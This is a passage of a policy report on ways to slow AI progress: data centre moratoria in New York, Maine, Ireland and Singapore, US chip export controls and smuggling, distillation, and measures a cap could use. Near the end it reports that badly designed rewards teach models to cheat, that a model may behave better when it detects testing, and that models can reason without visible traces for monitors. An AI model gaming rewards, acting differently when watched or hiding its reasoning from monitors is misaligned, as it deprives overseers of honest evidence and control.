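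Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide on the bill. Lawyers at Hodgson Russ expected a veto, because *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* describes her order as a substitute for the bill. The bill had not yet reached her on 2 December, when supporters rallied for her to sign it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). Signing it would close the gap in coverage between 20 and 50 megawatts. Otherwise, developers could avoid the moratorium by building several medium-sized sites in different places.

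### Maine, other states and local pauses

In April 2026, Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide moratorium, an 18-month freeze on new data centres above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reports that she would have signed it with an exemption for one project, at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The town hoped the project would bring new jobs. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up a council to recommend statewide rules.

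According to *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026), legislators in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July. Only those in Maine and New York had passed.

Cities and counties have gone much further. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by 5 August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these places wanted time to write building standards. Prince George's County in Maryland paused for six months in September 2025, and another Maryland county adopted a two-year pause in July 2026. Some pauses have led to longer restrictions. Charlotte, in North Carolina, extended its pause by 11 months, and Groton, in Connecticut, followed a one-year pause with a ban on data centres larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*.

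### How much capacity the freezes have affected

New York is a small part of the American market. The New York–New Jersey area had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275, about 17 times as much. One site planned in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI would use 1.4 gigawatts, more than the three large New York projects combined at their initial sizes.

In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, an average draw of 37 to 66 gigawatts. The three New York projects total 938 megawatts. If all three would have been running by 2028 and the pause delayed them beyond that year, national capacity would be roughly 1.4% to 2.5% lower. AI compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, so the industry would make up that loss in about five to ten days.

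The loss would be far larger, 18% to 32%, if developers would otherwise have built all 12 gigawatts in New York's queue by 2028. But a request for a connection costs little, and developers often ask several utilities about the same project. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after it began requiring large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less. The requirement followed a freeze on new data centres that lasted from 2023 until July 2025.

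Counts of blocked projects have a similar weakness. Data Center Watch's earlier tally found that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. That figure combines cancellations with delays of a few months, relies on developers' unverified budget announcements, and includes projects that met protests or lawsuits but no moratorium. It also doesn't subtract money that developers later spent elsewhere.

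New York's order may have a larger effect through investors' expectations. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, told Long and Webb that the industry was worried more about "the precedent" than about New York itself, since developers now have to assume that any state could do the same. Lenders who expect more freezes might ask for higher returns on every American project, so a freeze in a minor market could have national effects. Nobody has measured this, and a lobbyist has reasons to stress the harm.

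### Projects that move

Data centres can relocate more easily than most industries, because they deliver their output by cable and training runs don't need to be near customers. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, which argues for a freeze, describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. In Arizona, Tucson's council refused in August 2025 to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a new cooling design that used much less water.

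*Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* warns that local freezes may push construction into neighbouring areas with weaker rules, so the institute concludes that towns should press for statewide ones. By the same reasoning, a freeze in New York makes Pennsylvania more attractive to developers, and a national freeze would do the same for Canada or the Gulf states.

Blocked construction rarely all moves elsewhere, though, because developers need sites with enough electricity, which are scarce, and neighbours who will accept a data centre. A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three quarters of Americans opposed building data centres in their own area. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, complains that the country wants to win the AI race but would prefer another town to host the data centres. If enough towns act on that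 preference, developers will run out of suitable sites, and each further freeze will reduce total construction by more than the last. With dozens of local pauses in a country of more than 3,000 counties, the United States still seems far from that point.

### Dublin and Singapore after several years

Ireland and Singapore froze data centres before the current AI boom, so their experience shows what happens over a longer period.

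Ireland's grid operator began refusing new data centre connections around Dublin in about 2021 and expected to continue until 2028. Companies that already had contracts kept building and filling their sites, so data centres' share of Irish electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator allowed new data centres to connect if they provided enough generation or storage of their own to match their demand.

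New York's order has the same delay, because developers with complete applications can proceed. Such a freeze limits capacity only once developers have used up the permits and contracts they already hold. If AI can fully automate software engineering by 2030, as the AI Futures Project expects, a freeze on new permits in 2026 might have little effect until after the period it would need to cover.

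Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It resumed approvals in 2022 through a competition, and in 2023 chose four proposals totalling about 80 megawatts, roughly 6% of its existing capacity. Singapore's government controlled growth for years, which few local moratoria have managed. But operating capacity in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by 2025. Johor's government then began rejecting some projects because of the water and electricity they would need.

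Singapore's freeze was only one cause of Johor's growth. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, demand for AI rose everywhere, and Chinese companies wanted access to advanced chips outside China. Still, many of Johor's customers would have preferred Singapore, and Johor's new capacity is several times what Singapore approved in 2023. Across the region, the freeze seems to have changed where data centres were built much more than how many were built.

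### What a pause can win

Critics with very different politics agree that stopping construction doesn't settle how companies should build or use AI. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, written for the Brookings Institution, Turner Lee and West argue that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, make companies more open and bring the affected groups together. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that capping one type of building doesn't solve the underlying resource problems. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that freezes won't give the public control over how AI develops.

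The connection is weaker still for people who want to make AI safer. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls the federal moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to reduce the danger from AI. The first step can fail if developers upgrade old buildings, and the second can fail if they shift compute from customers to research.

Supporters reply that a pause gives governments time and a stronger position in negotiations. Liz Moran of the environmental law group Earthjustice wants New York to review the industry before the state suffers the "buyers' remorse" of others, according to *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul's order starts work during the pause on guidance for towns that bargain with developers, a review of water rules, and a possible fund through which data centres would pay for grid improvements. She also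 wants to repeal data centres' sales tax exemptions. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch considers a one-year pause too short and hopes to extend it to nearly three years.

The delay also puts construction jobs at risk. Mark McManus, who leads a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, says New York's pause will do nothing but destroy well-paid union jobs. Some of that work will be delayed rather than lost, but workers can't count on it if the developer has moved to another state.

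Ohio is the best case for supporters of moratoria, because the utility used its freeze to write a payment rule that remained in force after the freeze ended. Maine is harder to interpret. It ended its tax incentives even though the proposed freeze failed, so either the legislature could have made that change without proposing a moratorium, or the threat of one was enough. In both states, the lasting change made data centres more expensive to build but didn't limit their number. If New York's pause ends the same way, it will affect AI output mainly by raising costs, and falling computing prices will soon offset much of that increase.

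## Evidence from chip export controls

A data centre moratorium applies only within the jurisdiction that enacts it. American export controls on AI chips are the largest attempt so far to restrict an input to AI across borders, and they have a four-year record. They aim to hold back China without reducing the world's output of AI, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese company usually go to a customer elsewhere. The record is therefore good evidence on whether a government can keep chips from a determined buyer, but much weaker evidence on what would happen if the world made fewer chips.

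### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits. A year later BIS tightened the limits. According to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also extended the requirement to any company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia responded with another slower chip, the H20, and Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before BIS restricted it in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction three months later, and China then limited H20 imports.

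Other rules have been just as short-lived. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but four months later the new administration said it would not enforce the rule. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. Six weeks later it suspended that rule for a year. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), China suspended new controls on its rare earth exports in exchange.

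In January 2026, the US government began allowing licensed sales of some better chips to China. The conditions (Federal Register, 2026) cap shipments of each product to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States. This is a legal quota on AI chips, but it does not limit total production, and China's allowance doubles if American purchases double.

Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimated that this rented compute equalled about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

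A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. At half their rated speed, that many chips would take about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, so the threshold is high enough to exempt small users but too low to allow frontier training. Data centres that work together over a network count as one. Those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer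 is American.

The rule may not last in its current form. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. An outside expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen this before. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on exporting model weights, so it is easier to export a trained model from the United States than the chips used to train it.

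### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate averages two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted on their way to legitimate buyers. It reduces that figure to allow for errors in the allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and gives about 700,000.

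The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders detect a quarter of it, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Given the same evidence, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. Earlier estimates of smuggling from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower. They don't add much confidence, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure.

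Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest criminal case so far, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

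In that criminal case, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. A Texas company pleaded guilty in 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Reporters have found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

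Nvidia long denied that its best chips were reaching China illegally, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave up that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senators also want to know what the government knew. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

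In 2025 BIS had only about 600 employees to run every American export control, and a single officer stationed abroad covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many of the diverted chips seem to have passed. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee that year, Allen said that smugglers have also learned to deceive inspectors, and cited reporting on eight separate networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

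Smuggling profits are large enough to attract replacements for anyone who is caught. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If a smuggler buys four shipments for $100 million each, loses one to the authorities and sells the other three at double the price, the gain is $200 million before other expenses. Ignoring those expenses, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make the trade unprofitable. Selling restricted chips isn't a crime inside China, so American enforcement has to intercept the chips before they arrive.

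### What China has instead

Even with smuggling, China has far less compute than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. If American compute has grown 2.6-fold a year, as the world total has, China now has about as much as the United States had two years ago. These figures are based on where chips are located, so they leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

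Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, fills part of the gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about three quarters of the performance of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each have two and a half times the H100's performance. The Huawei chips are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, close to the central estimate for smuggling. Some of them weren't really made in China. Each 910C uses two processor dies, and TSMC had produced more than two million Ascend dies for intermediaries that passed them on to Huawei.

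Cottier and Bye also used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. It is probably one of the largest in China, but has only about 7% as much compute as the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030, but think the company is unlikely to catch up because export controls constrain its main ways of expanding. The controls cover both chips and the machines that make them, which are much larger, fewer and harder to hide than chips.

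### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in compute suggests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it depends partly on how often developers release.

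The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held since then. The models are still dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

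All these comparisons use publicly available models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months, and developers' unreleased models could make it longer. Amazon's example suggests that access to chips may not explain the whole lead. Its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's, although Amazon designs its own chips and can buy as many as it can pay for.

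A chip shortage could also lengthen the lag by making releases less frequent. If Moonshot released a major model every six months and each one arrived 64 days behind, its average lag over time would be about five months. If losing foreign chips doubled the time between releases to a year, the average would rise to about eight months, unless another Chinese developer filled the gap.

### Distillation

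Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, is one way to make up for a shortage of compute. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's owner may have used enormous amounts of compute on reinforcement learning to find good ways of solving hard problems, but the copier needs only the solutions. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) implies that output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens. At that price, ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $400,000.

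In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, but not all of it does, because they have also published original methods that American developers use. Distillation works best for skills that the stronger model readily demonstrates, and American developers try to stop their models from answering dangerous cybersecurity questions. This may be one reason why Chinese models lag further behind in cybersecurity than on general tests.

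If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to distil and would need more of the compute that the controls deny them.

### Failure or success

People who think the controls have failed point to the short lag. After four years of restrictions, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Chinese company's model second in the world at its launch, Willison reported. The model costs half as much as the one ranked first. The controls have also given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Huang told the Senate committee that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. On that view, each customer that switches to Huawei is a loss. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that constraints have helped push Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most capable model.

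Those who think the controls have worked point to China's limited compute, and the prices of chips there support this view. The $18 billion of H20s that China bought legally provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $82,000 for each. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so even at double that price they would have cost less than half as much as the legal chips. This comparison overstates the difference, because the H20 is better at inference than its raw speed suggests. But buyers who could easily get enough compute wouldn't pay either price.

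The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of output. A country can train one excellent model with a small share of the world's chips, especially if it can learn from others, but that share isn't enough to serve a billion people or run thousands of experiments at once. The controls have probably done more to limit how much AI Chinese companies can run than to delay their best models.

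This difference will matter more if AI takes over AI research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this becomes more of a research advantage as models do more of the work. In the simple model that Cotra used, research output depends equally on labour and compute, so nine times the compute gives three times the output if both countries have equally many researchers. If AI models do all the research, labour grows with compute as well, and output is nine times as large. A lead of a few months could then widen quickly. Parrack considers that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, which would offset part of this advantage.

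The new rule on rented chips could help to settle whether compute is what holds Chinese developers back. If it is, losing access to a million H100-equivalents should lengthen the lag, starting with models they train after the February deadline. If the lag stays at three months through 2027, compute can't have mattered much, or the rule didn't work. But as Parekh describes, the American government and AI companies moved against smuggling, rented chips and distillation in the same month, so researchers couldn't tell from a longer lag which of these had mattered.

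A fairer test would compare Chinese developers with each other. Those that rented most of their chips abroad should fall behind those that own chips in China, while measures against distillation should affect both groups. Black-market prices would also help, because the premium for smuggled chips would rise if compute became scarcer and vanish if buyers found enough elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the American government can't know how China uses compute without information about who is renting it, so even this test would need better records than exist today.

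### What carries over to a production cap

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute but only about 3% of the world's. Smuggling on that scale would hardly matter to a worldwide cap meant to slow job losses, but it could defeat one meant to prevent superintelligence. If one developer held all the chips in one place and ran them at half speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under four days. The chips are in fact spread among many buyers, and secretly gathering even a tenth of them in one building would be much harder than smuggling them a few hundred at a time. Tracking devices and inspections might catch a cluster that large, but the export controls have mostly operated without either.

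Chip companies would be less willing to cooperate with a production cap than with export controls. Under export controls, Nvidia could sell most of the chips it withheld from China to other buyers, and its revenue kept growing, but it still designed new products to fit just inside each limit. Under a cap, it couldn't replace the lost sales, so it would have a stronger reason to look for gaps in the rules and to lobby against them. Chip prices would rise everywhere, and smuggling would be profitable in every country instead of mainly in one.

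The way the rules have changed is also discouraging. The government took more than four years to restrict rented chips, although renting chips gave Chinese companies much the same benefit as importing them. In the meantime it imposed the H20 restriction, lifted it within three months, and traded another rule for rare earths. If governments bargained over a cap in the same way, companies would have good reason to wait for the next change, and Washington and Beijing will always have something to trade it for in their talks.

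The strongest evidence in favour of a cap comes from the controls on chipmaking machines, because Huawei's low output suggests that they have held better than the controls on finished chips. A cap at the factory would be even easier to enforce than either, since officials could count chips as TSMC made them without following each one to its buyer. TSMC's work for Huawei's intermediaries broke a rule about customers, but officials could have enforced a limit on total production without knowing who the customers were. However, officials could count chips only at factories they could enter. Chinese factories are outside American reach, and if China did not join the cap, the high price of chips elsewhere would give it a strong incentive to build more factories.

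## Measurement studies: which quantity a cap could be set on

Most supporters of limits worry about what models can do, which even a perfect count of chips would measure only indirectly. A cap needs a quantity that tracks capability or danger, that officials can know before a dangerous model exists, and that developers can't easily distort. Every quantity proposed so far falls short on at least one of these requirements.

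### Counting operations

Officials can calculate the FLOP in a training run from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Running 10,000 H100 chips at half their rated speed for two weeks gives about the same total. An inspector with the chip records can therefore check a developer's figure without reading its code.

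Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer could try to halve its operation count by treating two operations on short numbers as one. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prevent this by counting either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

FLOP appeals to legislators mainly because a developer knows the size of a training run before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms without naming them, and for years more compute reliably meant a better model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier laws relied on this link between compute and quality just as developers were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Caputo also thought the gains from pretraining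 might be levelling off. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes from OpenAI's figures that they weren't, but reasoning gave developers a second way to improve their models.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how many fewer with the equation

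*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They found *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

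After three years of sixfold annual gains, developers could train under a cap of 10^24 FLOP a model that would once have needed 6³ × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^26. That is more than fifty times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The estimate is very uncertain because *k* comes from only three model families. The plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of threefold a year, at which the same cap would permit the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years.

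The equation can also be used to estimate the effect of freezing the size of training runs. Frontier capability grew by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have supplied about 0.3 units of that. A freeze would therefore have removed a little under half of the progress, though the uncertainty in *k* means the share could be anywhere from a tenth to four fifths.

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that the drift has already made current law outdated. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on this figure had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. Anthropic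 has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, and expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls it bad news for any agreement that relies on watching large clusters. A reply in the same thread notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, Kaplan expects that a developer with no limit on its internal research could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

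### What a count of training leaves out

The drift is worse if a law counts only pretraining, since reinforcement learning can add much capability afterwards. California's law avoids this by counting later training too. Scher and colleagues propose a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Without that ceiling, anyone could download an existing model and legally use ten times as much compute to improve it.

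A developer can run an old model for months to write practice problems and solutions, then train a new model on them. Generating this data is inference, so a count of training compute leaves out the compute it uses.

A model can also use more compute on each answer. A model with 100 billion weights uses roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16. The longer answer may be far better, but the extra operations don't count toward training compute.

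### Total compute

A limit on all the compute a company uses for research would cover experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning. Officials would multiply the number of chips by the hours they run, and wouldn't have to decide where one training run ends and another begins. The limit would also slow the search for better methods, because that search needs compute, which Kaplan still considers perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

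The AI Futures Project's 70% rule implies a tenfold cut in research compute. In Cotra's simple model, that cut would reduce research output to about a third, or to a tenth if AI models did all the research. Total research compute is therefore a better quantity to cap than the size of a single run for slowing AI progress. But it is a poor measure of danger, because it doesn't show which models a company has built, and the same amount of compute produces more capability each year.

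### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a measure closer to capability. One such measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Suppose a model reads "I really" and gives the next word, "like", a probability of 0.5, then gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.125. Raschka explains that the first step is to average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which are 0.69 and 2.08. The average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

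In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for its own models for the first time. On text from its own codebase, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. From GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

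Those small steps brought large changes. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, lists fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki favors the measure because one number covers many abilities, doesn't saturate as tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It could therefore give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. But the scale doesn't show which abilities will appear at which score, so any first limit would be a guess.

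OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. At the recent rate, OpenAI's best model would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

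The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then used two years' worth of improvements at once. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small set of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

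Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Regulators could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also need a common test text that no developer had trained on.

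### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's own losses, along with scores on its in-house capability index. The table gives some of the figures, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported them. The two companies measured loss on different text and in different units, so the losses are comparable only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
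|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
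| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised the score by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Among Anthropic's latest models, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

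Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure if it becomes a limit. A developer could make the loss look worse without harming the finished product by changing how training winds down or adding other goals to pretraining. Customers never see the loss, so a worse figure would barely hurt the company. The developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors to look weaker on a capability index.

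Kaplan's most serious objection is about safety. A cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic scored misaligned behaviour in four models that had gone through the same training after pretraining. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. It may have behaved better for that reason, and four models are too few to rule this out.

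Pretraining carries its own risk. OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. That is reassuring only if the monitors improve at least as fast as the models they check.

Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan would rely on perplexity alone, so they disagree less than it seems from their exchange. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. If governments had answered the 2023 open letter with only a perplexity limit, set just below GPT-4's log-perplexity at, say, 0.90, OpenAI could still have released o3.

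### Capability indices as legal triggers

To build a capability index, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *D* is the difficulty of a test and *α* is how sharply its scores rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. GPT-4o came out at a capability of 1.77 and o3 at 2.51. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 3, they would score 33% and 82%. On one with a difficulty of zero, both would score above 99%, and the test couldn't tell them apart.

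Individual tests wear out in this way. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a standard test, contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would score near 93%. An index stays useful because its managers can add harder tests. But each addition can change every model's score, and even splitting one test into two similar halves doubles its weight. A company on the wrong side of a legal limit would challenge the choice of tests.

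The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07, with a range from 153.04 to 157.24. If a law set the threshold at 155, a court could not confidently say which side the model was on. Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on its own private tests, so a profile titled *Epoch AI* warns that Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the public ones. A law that used the index as a trigger would need to specify a single official version.

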